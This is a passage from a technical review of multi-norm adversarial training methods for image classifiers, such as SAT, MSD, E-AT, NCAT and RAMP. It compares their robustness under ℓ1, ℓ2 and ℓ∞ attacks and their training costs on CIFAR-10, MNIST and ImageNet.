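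A result for stochastic adversarial training (SAT) supports that explanation. Madaan and colleagues introduced SAT, which picks one norm at random for each batch of images and runs only that norm's attack. Over many batches, it minimises the same average loss as AVG. Croce and Hein trained SAT on MNIST with 50 steps of APGD for its ℓ1 attack and reached a union accuracy of 53.9%, averaged over several runs.

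That is 33 points higher than the AVG network, which had practically the same objective, and 5 points higher than MSD. The training schedules also differed, but the 33-point gap suggests that on MNIST the quality of the attacks used in training matters more than the choice between AVG, MAX and MSD.

Researchers still use MSD as a baseline. In 2026, *Robust CurveMoE* compared it with a method that sends each image to a combination of expert networks. MSD's union accuracy was 15.21% on CIFAR-100 and 35.84% on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The newer method scored 3.0 and 3.8 points higher, a modest gain but larger than the difference between MAX and MSD in Croce and Hein's experiments.

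### What the methods cost

The attacks take up almost all the time in adversarial training. AVG and MAX run one attack per norm, so their training time grows in proportion to the number of norms. With three norms, they take about three times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh called this growth an open problem. AVG also needs more memory because the network trains on several copies of each image at once. For their CIFAR-10 network, Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the number of images per batch and double the number of training steps.

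MSD is faster than running three separate attacks because its three candidates come from one gradient. Each iteration needs three forward passes to compare the losses, but only one backward pass to compute the gradient. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of time, an ordinary PGD step takes 3, a step of all three separate attacks takes 9, and an MSD step takes 5, or 6 if the program repeats the forward pass for the chosen candidate. MSD should therefore take between 1.7 and 2 times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

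Croce and Hein's timings match this estimate well, but Madaan and colleagues' do not:

| Experiment | ℓ∞ only | AVG | MAX | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein, ResNet-18, seconds per pass through the data | 151 | 479 | 466 | 306 |
| Croce and Hein, WideResNet-28-10, seconds per pass | 922 | 2,771 | 2,479 | 1,554 |
| Madaan and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10, total hours | 4.5 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 16.7 |

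In the first two rows, MSD takes 2.0 and 1.7 times as much computation as ℓ∞ training, while AVG and MAX take between 2.7 and 3.2 times as much. In the third, MSD takes at least as much computation as the others, probably because the methods took different numbers of steps. MSD saves computation at each step, so an MSD attack with many steps can require as much as three shorter attacks. With Maini and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 settings, for instance, MAX computes 140 gradients for each batch and MSD computes 50, which is still five times as many as in a ten-step attack on one norm.

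With the same number of steps, MSD gives the same union accuracy as MAX in about two thirds of the training time. SAT takes about as long as training on one norm because it runs only one attack per batch. In Croce and Hein's comparison on the ResNet-18, SAT took 161 seconds per pass and reached a union accuracy of 40.4%, while AVG took 479 seconds and reached 40.1%. Running all three attacks on every image therefore gave AVG no measurable gain over choosing one at random.

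MAX also wastes computation on ℓ2 attacks. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, they take up about a third of its attack time, but it almost never trains on the perturbations they produce. MSD computes an ℓ2 candidate at every step, but Croce and Hein found that it hardly ever kept one.

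## Training on the two extreme norms and fine-tuning existing models

Much of the computation in AVG, MAX and MSD is wasted. Without it, each pass through the data takes about as much computation as it does when training on a single norm. Starting from a network that is already robust to one norm also reduces the number of passes from dozens to a few.

### One norm per batch

Madaan and colleagues based SAT's random choice of one norm per batch on the conjecture that training has to cover all the perturbation sets over time, but not all at once. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, SAT took 5.5 hours, a third as long as AVG, and reached about the same union accuracy, 35.0%. MAX was still 4.7 points ahead, so they added two components to SAT:

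- A consistency penalty, which is large when the network gives different class probabilities to an image, its adversarial version and a noisy version.
- A second network that generates the noise. It learns to produce noisy images that, when the classifier trains on them, lower its loss under the sampled attack.

The penalty with ordinary random noise raised union accuracy to 40.6%, and the noise generator raised it to 41.4%, for a total of 8.4 hours.

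These additions did not help in a later comparison. When Croce and Hein trained WideResNet-28-10s at the usual radii, plain SAT reached 45.7% union accuracy and took 925 seconds per pass, while the full method reached 43.3% and took 1,500 seconds. They ran the full method with its original code but trained SAT with the stronger APGD attack and a different loss. Better adversarial training can apparently provide at least as much robustness as the extra components.

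### Dropping ℓ2 and weighting the other two norms

Extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT) also runs one attack per batch, but chooses only between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Croce and Hein justify leaving out ℓ2 with the convex-hull argument, which covers the ℓ2 target at the usual CIFAR-10 radii.

For training from scratch, they found that alternating between the two norms or choosing at random already works well. Fine-tuning starts from a network that is much weaker under one norm than the other, so they choose the weaker norm more often:

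P(ℓ1) = e1 / (e1 + e∞)  and  P(ℓ∞) = e∞ / (e1 + e∞)

Here e1 and e∞ are running averages of the network's error under each attack during training. Each average uses only the batches on which that attack ran, so the rule needs no extra attacks. Both averages restart with every pass through the data.

Test accuracies give an idea of these probabilities. An ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 7.7% under ℓ1 and 48.1% under ℓ∞, so its errors are 92.3% and 51.9%. The rule would choose ℓ1 with probability 92.3 / (92.3 + 51.9), or 64%. After fine-tuning, the errors are 51.3% and 55.7%, and the probability of ℓ1 falls to 48%. An ℓ1-trained ResNet-18 has errors of 39.7% under ℓ1 and 78.0% under ℓ∞, so the rule would start by choosing ℓ∞ 66% of the time.

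The weighting matters less than the choice of norms. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18, the weighting gave the same union accuracy as choosing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ equally often. It added 0.5 points for an ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 and 0.7 for an ℓ1-trained one, with a spread between runs of 0.3 to 0.8 points. The largest gain was from 45.1% to 46.4%, on a WideResNet-28-10 trained from scratch. Training that network took 921 seconds per pass, the same as training on ℓ∞ alone, while MAX took 2,479 seconds per pass and reached 47.4%.

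On MNIST, the ℓ2 ball inside the hull has a smaller radius than the one used in testing, so E-AT should be less robust under ℓ2 than SAT, which trains on ℓ2. E-AT's ℓ2 accuracy was indeed lower, at 56.4% compared with 65.7%, and its union accuracy was 50.6% compared with 53.9%. E-AT's results varied by almost four points between runs, so the difference in union accuracy alone would be weak evidence.

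Croce and Hein then used E-AT to fine-tune an ℓ2-trained MNIST network at larger radii (ε∞ = 0.33 and ε1 = 14). These radii expand the ℓ2 ball inside the hull to a radius of about 2.16, just above the test radius of 2. After five passes, accuracy was 65.9% under ℓ2 and 56.2% under the union. Training from scratch worked less well at the larger radii than at the standard ones, so the network's existing ℓ2 robustness probably helped too.

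### Three passes of fine-tuning

Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 with each method for three passes through CIFAR-10 to compare how well the methods extend its robustness. The accuracies are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Fine-tuning | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | – |
| SAT | 83.5 | 43.5 | 68.0 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
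| AVG | 84.2 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 | 160 |

E-AT, MAX and MSD perform about equally well, given that results vary by up to 0.8 points between runs. The three passes take eight minutes on one GPU with E-AT, 15 with MSD and 23 with MAX. The network gains 41.0 points of ℓ1 accuracy and loses 3.8 points of ℓ∞ accuracy.

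Fine-tuning is still faster even without an existing ℓ∞-trained network. At the measured speeds, 80 passes of ℓ∞ training followed by three of E-AT take about 3.5 hours. Training with MAX from scratch takes 10.4 hours and gives a union accuracy of 44.0%, about two points higher than the three-pass fine-tuning. In one experiment, 15 passes of E-AT instead of three closed most of that gap, reaching 43.2%, and raised accuracy on unaltered images to 84.6%.

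The starting norm matters somewhat. E-AT reached a union accuracy of 42.2% when fine-tuning a network trained against ℓ∞, 40.3% for ℓ1 and 39.4% for ℓ2. Starting from a network already fully trained against ℓ∞ helps because it is the hardest of the three norms at these radii. MAX beat E-AT from the other two starting points, by 1.2 and 0.6 points.

### What the speed suggests about learned features

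A network that goes from 7.7% to nearly 50% under ℓ1 in eight minutes may already have had most of the features it needed. On this view, ℓ∞ training teaches features that are also useful against ℓ1 attacks, and fine-tuning mainly changes how much the network relies on each. Croce and Hein's runs with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 provide a partial check:

| Starting network | Passes of E-AT | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
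|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 66.6 | 29.9 | 38.5 | 29.8 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 3 | 82.3 | 43.4 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| Ordinary | 15 | 76.0 | 40.2 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
| ℓ∞-trained | 15 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 52.1 | 43.2 |

After three passes, the ℓ∞-trained network was 11.4 points ahead of the ordinary network in union accuracy, so its earlier training helped. But the ordinary network gained almost as much accuracy under ℓ1, rising from 0.0% to 38.5%, while the ℓ∞-trained network gained 40.3 points. Under the ℓ1 attack, both networks still correctly classified about 58% of the images they had classified correctly without an attack.

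A fast rise in ℓ1 accuracy is weak evidence that an ℓ∞-trained network already contains ℓ1-robust features, because a network without any adversarial training shows nearly the same rise. The earlier training more clearly helps the network keep its ℓ∞ robustness and its accuracy on unaltered images. The network without adversarial training loses 27.8 points of that accuracy. Freezing all but the last layer and checking whether ℓ1 robustness still appears would test for such features more directly.

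Averaging the weights of different networks also indicates how much fine-tuning changes them. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) took an ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-28-10 and a copy fine-tuned against ℓ1, and built new networks from weighted averages of their parameters. These averages, called model soups, only work when the parameters of the two networks correspond to each other. As the share of the ℓ1 copy increased, ℓ1 accuracy rose gradually and ℓ∞ accuracy fell gradually. The two networks were therefore still similar enough to average after ten passes of fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning adjusts the existing network rather than making it learn from scratch.

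A soup lets its user choose a balance between norms without further training. When ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 versions were available, mixing only the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions, the same two norms E-AT uses, gave the best union accuracy, 42.0%, compared with 47.2% for MAX. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together, both MAX and SAT achieved better combinations of robustness than any of the soups.

### Larger networks

Short fine-tuning makes multi-norm training practical for networks that would take very long to train from scratch. Adversarial training of a WideResNet-70-16 with extra data took more than 10,000 seconds per pass, so 80 passes would take over nine days. Croce and Hein instead fine-tuned public CIFAR-10 models with E-AT for three passes. Each entry gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images before and after fine-tuning.

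| Network | Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞ | 50.9 → 46.0 | 5.0 → 49.2 | 5.0 → 43.4 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | ℓ∞ | 56.6 → 49.3 | 8.5 → 51.2 | 8.5 → 46.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (first) | ℓ∞ | 59.1 → 52.6 | 8.0 → 54.0 | 8.0 → 48.7 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (second) | ℓ∞ | 62.9 → 53.9 | 10.8 → 56.9 | 10.8 → 50.1 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ∞ | 65.6 → 54.3 | 8.1 → 58.3 | 8.1 → 51.2 |
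| WideResNet-70-16 | ℓ2 | 43.1 → 51.9 | 34.6 → 58.8 | 32.4 → 49.7 |

The union accuracy of 51.2% was the highest reported at the time, but it came with a loss of 11.3 points under ℓ∞. Networks with the highest ℓ∞ accuracy generally lost the most. The ResNet-50 kept 90% of its ℓ∞ accuracy, while the ℓ∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 kept 83%. Fine-tuning reduced the WideResNet-70-16's ℓ∞ lead over the second WideResNet-28-10 from 2.7 points to 0.4, which is less than the sampling error. Some of the progress on ℓ∞ leaderboards may therefore disappear once a network also has to resist ℓ1 attacks, at least with such short fine-tuning. Jiang and Singh designed RAMP partly to reduce this loss.

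After fine-tuning, the two WideResNet-70-16 models are within 2.4 points of each other under ℓ∞ and 0.5 points under ℓ1, although they started 22.5 and 26.5 points apart. Their final robustness probably depends more on the shared architecture, data and fine-tuning than on the norm each was first trained on.

### ImageNet

One pass of E-AT was enough to give ImageNet models some robustness to all three norms at the usual radii:

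| Network | Trained against | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (first) | ℓ∞ | 62.9 → 58.0 | 29.8 → 27.3 | 17.7 → 41.1 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 0.0 → 21.7 |
| ResNet-50 (second) | ℓ∞ | 68.2 → 60.1 | 36.7 → 29.2 | 15.6 → 42.1 | 0.0 → 24.5 | 0.0 → 22.6 |
| DeiT-S | ℓ∞ | 66.4 → 62.6 | 35.6 → 32.2 | 40.1 → 46.1 | 3.1 → 24.8 | 3.1 → 23.6 |
| XCiT-S | ℓ∞ | 72.8 → 68.0 | 41.7 → 36.4 | 45.3 → 51.3 | 2.7 → 28.4 | 2.7 → 26.7 |
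| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 58.7 → 56.7 | 25.0 → 26.7 | 40.5 → 41.0 | 14.0 → 25.4 | 13.5 → 23.1 |

The first ResNet-50's ℓ2 accuracy more than doubled, roughly matching that of the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 from the same group, although its training included no ℓ2 attacks. This is good evidence for leaving ℓ2 out at these radii, where the hull contains an ℓ2 ball of almost exactly the test radius. SAT, which uses ℓ2 attacks, reached a union accuracy of only 19.4% from the same starting network.

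Here ℓ1 is the hardest norm, and it also makes E-AT slower than training on ℓ∞ alone. Croce and Hein used 15 steps for each ℓ1 attack and 5 for each ℓ∞ attack, so a pass took about 13.5 hours with E-AT and 6 hours with ℓ∞ alone. Two more passes on the ℓ2-trained network added only 0.6 points of union accuracy.

Croce and Hein describe these as the first multi-norm results on ImageNet, but *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) had already reported robust ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 models on that dataset. Its method, SNAP, adds random noise to single-norm training instead of training against more attacks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, SNAP raised union accuracy from 4.8% to 36.3% and lowered ℓ∞ accuracy only from 45.3% to 44.0%.

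Some full training runs still use only the two extreme norms. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compares optimizers by training on ImageNet for 100 epochs, sampling either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 perturbations for each batch.

### Attacks outside the ℓp family

Croce and Hein also tested SAT and E-AT against the eight unfamiliar attacks on which MAX had done better than AVG and MSD. These attacks could change 18 pixels freely, place a 5 by 5 patch or a one-pixel frame on the image, or add adversarially chosen fog, snow, Gabor noise (a striped texture), elastic warping or JPEG-based changes. The table gives the accuracy of WideResNet-28-10s on CIFAR-10 after each kind of training.

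| Attack | Ordinary | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | SAT | MAX | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.1 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 40.9 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| Patch | 8.1 | 21.6 | 25.0 | 41.3 | 36.7 | 34.6 | 37.7 |
| Frame | 2.6 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 29.3 | 32.7 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 47.3 | 36.0 | 44.9 | 35.6 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 3.9 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 29.0 | 35.0 | 33.4 |
| Gabor | 35.0 | 52.5 | 43.5 | 41.2 | 49.8 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
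| Elastic | 0.2 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| All eight | 0.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 15.9 |

E-AT beats the best single-norm network only on frames and JPEG-based changes. It does better across all eight types of change because it is not very weak against any of them, whereas the ℓ∞-trained network fails against pixel changes and the ℓ1-trained one is weak against snow and frames. The 0.6-point gap between E-AT and MAX is within the sampling error, but their lead over single-norm training is larger than that error.

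The best worst-case accuracy is still only 15.9%, about half of E-AT's accuracy under its most damaging single attack, so different attacks often succeed on different images. Multi-norm training also did not generally improve accuracy on corruptions that are not optimised against the network, such as blur and random noise. E-AT's accuracy on these was 71.3%, compared with 71.6% for the ordinary network and 79.2% for the ℓ2-trained one.

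Defenders who know about such attacks can train on them directly, but E-AT's sampling rule then works less well. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) extended the rule to any number of attacks. They started from an ℓ2-trained WideResNet-28-10 and added a spatial warping attack, then ℓ∞, then a colour-changing attack, fine-tuning for ten passes each time. After the last step, union accuracy over the four attacks was 29.4% with the sampling rule and 36.0% with MAX. That step took 2.3 hours with the rule and 8.5 hours with MAX.

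Most of the difference came from warping, where accuracy was 44.8% with the rule and 57.5% with MAX. Training on one attack per batch is nearly as good as MAX for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, but not for every mixture of attacks.

### Attacks with a single step

E-AT still runs a ten-step attack on every CIFAR-10 batch. Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, reduced this to one step with a method called NCAT. One-step attacks invite catastrophic overfitting, especially under ℓ1, so the design has several parts to prevent it:

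1. Choose ℓ1 and ℓ∞ for alternate batches, and add a little random noise to each image.
2. Take one steepest step to raise the ordinary loss plus λ·‖f(X + Δ) − f(X)‖∗. Here f(X) holds the network's outputs for the whole batch, with one row per image.
3. Train the network to lower its loss on the unaltered images plus the same penalty for the perturbed ones.
4. Increase the radius and λ steadily from zero, and hold them at full size for the last ten or so passes.
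5. Keep a running average of the network's weights, and use the averaged network at the end.

Here ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is larger when the outputs for different images change in different directions. For example, it is about 4.2 if two images' outputs both change by (3, 0), but 6 if one changes by (3, 0) and the other by (0, 3). Maximising it therefore produces more varied perturbations within a batch.

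ℓ1 training needed both the nuclear norm penalty and a growing radius. Sriramanan and colleagues measured an ℓ1 accuracy of 1.2% when they used the penalty with a fixed radius, or 36.1% if they stopped training before the collapse. Growing the radius without the penalty only delayed the collapse. With both, accuracy averaged 55.5% over five runs, and no run collapsed.

For the union of all three norms, NCAT reached 42.6% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, about the same as E-AT's 42.4%. A version with a larger λ reached 43.7%, close to MAX's 44.0%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was only 77.5%. On a WideResNet-28-10, NCAT reached 44.6%, behind E-AT's 46.4% and MAX's 47.4%.

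The saving is smaller than the change from ten steps to one suggests. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, ordinary ten-step adversarial training needs the equivalent of 33 forward passes per batch and NCAT about 10, because the penalty requires outputs for both versions of each image. NCAT also trained the ResNet-18 for 100 passes instead of 80, so the whole run should need about 2.6 times less computation than E-AT. (The paper lists MSD at 50 attack steps, but the MSD accuracies it quotes are from Croce and Hein's networks, which used 10.)

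Running ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on every batch tripled the computation needed for attacks and lowered union accuracy to 40.4%. Raising the share of batches in which NCAT used ℓ∞ from 40% to 60% lowered accuracy under ℓ1 from 48.8% to 45.1% and raised it under ℓ∞ from 44.7% to 46.5%. Union accuracy hardly changed, going from 42.4% to 42.0%.

The version that trains only on ℓ1 gives the most direct evidence of how ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness are related. Its ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 55.9% under ℓ1 and 38.0% under ℓ∞, compared with 59.5% and 22.1% for Croce and Hein's ℓ1-trained network. Its accuracy was therefore 3.6 points lower under ℓ1 and 4.8 points lower on unaltered images, but 15.9 points higher under ℓ∞, which neither network trained on. Much of the poor transfer from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ thus depends on how the network is trained and is not inherent to ℓ1 robustness.

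## Preserving one kind of robustness while adding another

Fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 attacks removes much of its ℓ∞ robustness. Jiang and Singh found that even with E-AT, which also trains on ℓ∞ attacks, the network loses much of this robustness in the first epoch on CIFAR-10. On the training images, their method, RAMP, kept 14% more union accuracy than E-AT and 28% more than ℓ1 fine-tuning.

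RAMP penalizes differences between the network's predictions under two attacks. When training from scratch, it also mixes in part of the update that ordinary training would make.

### Tying two predictions together

RAMP trains against only two norms, which Jiang and Singh call the key trade-off pair. They test each single-norm network against attacks in the norm it was trained on, then choose the two norms with the lowest accuracies. For Croce and Hein's ResNet-18s, these accuracies are 48.1% for ℓ∞, 59.5% for ℓ1 and 68.7% for ℓ2, so the pair is ℓ∞ and ℓ1. E-AT always uses these two norms, whereas RAMP's rule can select ℓ2 with different radii.

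The rule measures how hard each attack is to resist, not how much two kinds of robustness conflict. Its result is still sensible at the usual radii, because fine-tuning experiments show the strongest conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

For each batch, RAMP attacks every image under both norms. Write p∞ and p1 for the class probabilities that the network gives to the two attacked versions of an image, and nc for the number of images it still classifies correctly under ℓ∞. The loss has two parts:

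L_KL = (1/nc) · sum over images correct under ℓ∞ of [ sum over classes j of p∞(j) · log( p∞(j) / p1(j) ) ]

L_max = average over all images of the larger of the two attack losses

L = L_max + λ · L_KL

L_max is the MAX loss restricted to two norms. L_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they become more different.

Suppose an image belongs to the first of three classes, and the network's predicted probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the ℓ∞ attack and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) under the ℓ1 attack. The network is right under ℓ∞ and wrong under ℓ1. The larger attack loss is −log 0.3, or 1.20, and the divergence is 0.37. With λ = 0.5, the image contributes 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 1.39 to the total loss if it is the only one in the batch. If the network had also been wrong under ℓ∞, the image would have been left out of the penalty,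 since copying a wrong prediction would not help.

The penalty targets union accuracy more directly than AVG or E-AT does, because making the model's predictions agree on images it classifies correctly under one attack should increase the number it classifies correctly under both.

### Borrowing from ordinary training

The other component came from an observation about ordinary training. When Jiang and Singh trained a network normally for 50 passes before starting ℓ∞ adversarial training, it ended up more accurate both on unaltered images and under attack. They concluded that ordinary updates contain something useful for robustness, and designed a way to extract it during each pass:

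1. From the current parameters θ, train one copy for a pass on unaltered images and another for a pass on attacked images.
2. Subtract θ from each copy to get the ordinary update gn and the adversarial update ga.
3. For each layer, compute the cosine of the angle between the two updates: cos = (gn · ga) / (‖gn‖2 · ‖ga‖2).
4. Set gp = cos · gn for the layer if the cosine is positive, and gp = 0 otherwise.
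5. Move the parameters to θ + β·gp + (1 − β)·ga, with β = 0.5.

Suppose a layer has two weights, with an ordinary update gn = (3, 0) and an adversarial update ga = (3, 4). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so gp = 0.6gn = (1.8, 0), and the layer moves by the average of gp and ga, which is (2.4, 2). This step is shorter than the adversarial update alone and points more in the ordinary direction. If the two updates opposed each other, the method would discard the ordinary one and take half the adversarial step.

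Jiang and Singh call this gradient projection and prove, under some assumptions, that it usually comes closer to the update that unlimited data would give than plain adversarial training does. But their proof uses the true projection of ga onto gn, which in this example is (3, 0) rather than (1.8, 0). The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

### Results on a ResNet-18

The table compares RAMP with earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii. The RAMP figures are averages over five runs, and the other figures come from Croce and Hein.

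| Training | Method | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | E-AT | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| | MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| | RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1 | 45.5 | 66.6 | 48.4 | 44.0 |
| | RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Three passes from an ℓ∞-trained network | E-AT | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| | MAX | 82.2 | 45.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 42.2 |
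| | MSD | 82.2 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| | RAMP, λ = 0.5 | 81.5 | 45.5 | 66.4 | 47.0 | 42.9 |
| | RAMP, λ = 1.5 | 81.1 | 45.4 | 66.1 | 47.2 | 43.1 |

When models are trained from scratch, RAMP reaches its headline union accuracy of 44.6% only with λ = 5. With λ = 2, the setting used in the main experiments, it has the same union accuracy as MAX but is 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. Its 0.6-point lead over MAX at λ = 5 is no larger than the spread between runs.

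In fine-tuning, RAMP's large early advantage over E-AT shrinks to 0.7 points after three passes. The ℓ∞-trained network started at 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞, of which E-AT loses 3.8 points and RAMP loses 2.6. However, RAMP is 1.7 points less accurate than E-AT under ℓ1 and 1.2 points less accurate on unaltered images. E-AT must therefore regain in the second and third passes some of the ℓ∞ robustness it loses in the first.

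RAMP's advantage over E-AT is clearer with longer fine-tuning. After 15 passes, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.9%, compared with 43.2% for E-AT. RAMP's union accuracy was slightly higher than when it was trained from scratch, and its accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 83.0%.

RAMP's small advantage in short fine-tuning appears only when the network starts with ℓ∞ robustness. It reached 41.5% from an ℓ1-trained ResNet-18, the same as MAX, and 39.4% from an ℓ2-trained one, the same as E-AT and 0.6 points below MAX.

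### What each part contributes

Jiang and Singh did not publish a table that removes one component of RAMP at a time, but some of their comparisons come close.

Fine-tuning uses the pairing loss without gradient projection. At these radii MAX almost never selects the ℓ2 example, so it is nearly the same as L_max alone. RAMP's lead of 0.7 to 0.9 points over MAX in three passes of fine-tuning is therefore a rough estimate of what the pairing penalty adds. The exact form of the penalty matters little. The original divergence gave 43.1%, a squared difference gave 43.5%, and a measure based on the angle between the predictions gave 42.9%. A larger λ lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

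Gradient projection was tested on its own only under ℓ∞. It raised the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 from 47.4% to 48.3% under AutoAttack and from 84.2% to 84.5% on unaltered images. It adds little training time, since the extra pass of ordinary training took 6 seconds and the adversarial pass took 78. It is unclear whether gradient projection helps union accuracy, because training from scratch with both components at λ = 2 gave no gain over MAX.

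CURE, a certified training method, borrows both the pairing penalty and the selected updates from ordinary training. The penalty added more than the updates did, which gives it some indirect support, though certified accuracy may respond differently.

RAMP's results are less encouraging when a WideResNet-28-10 is trained from scratch. RAMP reached 44.6% with its usual loss and 45.8% with TRADES, a loss that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stable predictions under attack. Jiang and Singh's own E-AT network reached 44.0%, but Croce and Hein had reported 46.4% for E-AT and 47.4% for MAX on the same architecture. Their code for these experiments wasn't public, and the RAMP networks trained for only 30 passes over the data, so the shortfall may come from the training schedule. Still, no published result shows RAMP beating a well-trained MAX network of this size when both are trained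 from scratch.

### Fine-tuning larger networks

RAMP's best results come from fine-tuning large ℓ∞-trained networks. Each entry gives the accuracy with E-AT and then with RAMP. Jiang and Singh measured both with AutoAttack on all the test images. The two WideResNet-28-10s and the WideResNet-70-16 had been trained with extra data.

| Dataset | Network | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
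| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 85.3 / 84.3 | 46.5 / 47.0 | 45.3 / 46.5 | 41.6 / 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | 87.8 / 87.1 | 49.0 / 49.7 | 49.8 / 50.4 | 45.1 / 46.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 (first) | 89.3 / 89.2 | 51.8 / 55.9 | 53.3 / 55.7 | 47.9 / 52.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 (second) | 89.8 / 89.4 | 54.4 / 55.9 | 56.0 / 56.0 | 50.5 / 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 | 89.6 / 90.6 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 58.0 / 57.9 | 51.6 / 53.3 |
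| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 58.2 / 55.6 | 26.9 / 25.1 | 18.8 / 22.4 | 17.8 / 20.9 |
| ImageNet | XCiT-S | 68.4 / 66.0 | 38.1 / 35.7 | 23.8 / 30.0 | 23.4 / 29.1 |

The WideResNet-70-16 gives the clearest evidence that the pairing penalty works as intended. Compared with E-AT, RAMP raised its union accuracy by 1.7 points while changing its accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ1 by at most 0.3 points each. The share of test images that the network classified correctly under the ℓ∞ attack but misclassified under another norm fell from 2.8% with E-AT to 1.4% with RAMP. Union accuracy rose mainly because the network got more of the same images right under both attacks.

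The gains on the other CIFAR-10 networks are between 1.7 and 2.4 points, except for a 4.8-point gain on the first WideResNet-28-10. That figure may be unreliable, because RAMP's ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracies for that network are identical to those for the second WideResNet-28-10, which could be a copying error.

On ImageNet, RAMP lowers ℓ∞ accuracy. ℓ1 is the limiting norm there, and L_max shifts training towards whichever attack does more damage. XCiT-S loses 2.4 points under ℓ∞ and gains 6.2 under ℓ1, which raises its union accuracy from 23.4% to 29.1%.

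The size of RAMP's ImageNet gain over E-AT is uncertain, because Croce and Hein had reported higher union accuracies for E-AT than Jiang and Singh did from the same starting networks (26.7% for XCiT-S and 21.7% for the ResNet-50). The discrepancy is mostly in ℓ1 accuracy, so either Jiang and Singh tested with a stronger ℓ1 attack or their E-AT networks were weaker. Compared with Croce and Hein's figures, RAMP would be 2.4 points ahead on XCiT-S and 0.8 points behind on the ResNet-50.

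RAMP takes about twice as long to train as E-AT because it attacks every image under two norms. On a ResNet-18, one training epoch takes 157 seconds with RAMP, 78 with E-AT and 219 with MAX.

RAMP also did better than MAX and E-AT against attacks it hadn't trained on. Jiang and Singh tested WideResNet-28-10s against a sparse pixel attack, fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warping and JPEG-based changes. The share of images classified correctly under all six was 26.1% with RAMP, 24.4% with MAX and 21.9% with E-AT. On a ResNet-18, RAMP led MAX by 5.3 points.

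### Tying predictions to the unaltered image

Another option is to keep the network's outputs under attack close to its outputs on the unaltered image. Dai and colleagues give a simple reason why this should limit forgetting. Let h(x) be the logits, the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities, and let dk(x) be the furthest that attack k can move them. If moving the logits by one unit changes the loss by at most M, neither attack can move the loss by more than M·dk(x) from its value on the unaltered image. Apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the number of images grows, this gives:

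loss under attack 1 − loss under attack 2 ≤ M · average over images of [ d1(x) + d2(x) ]

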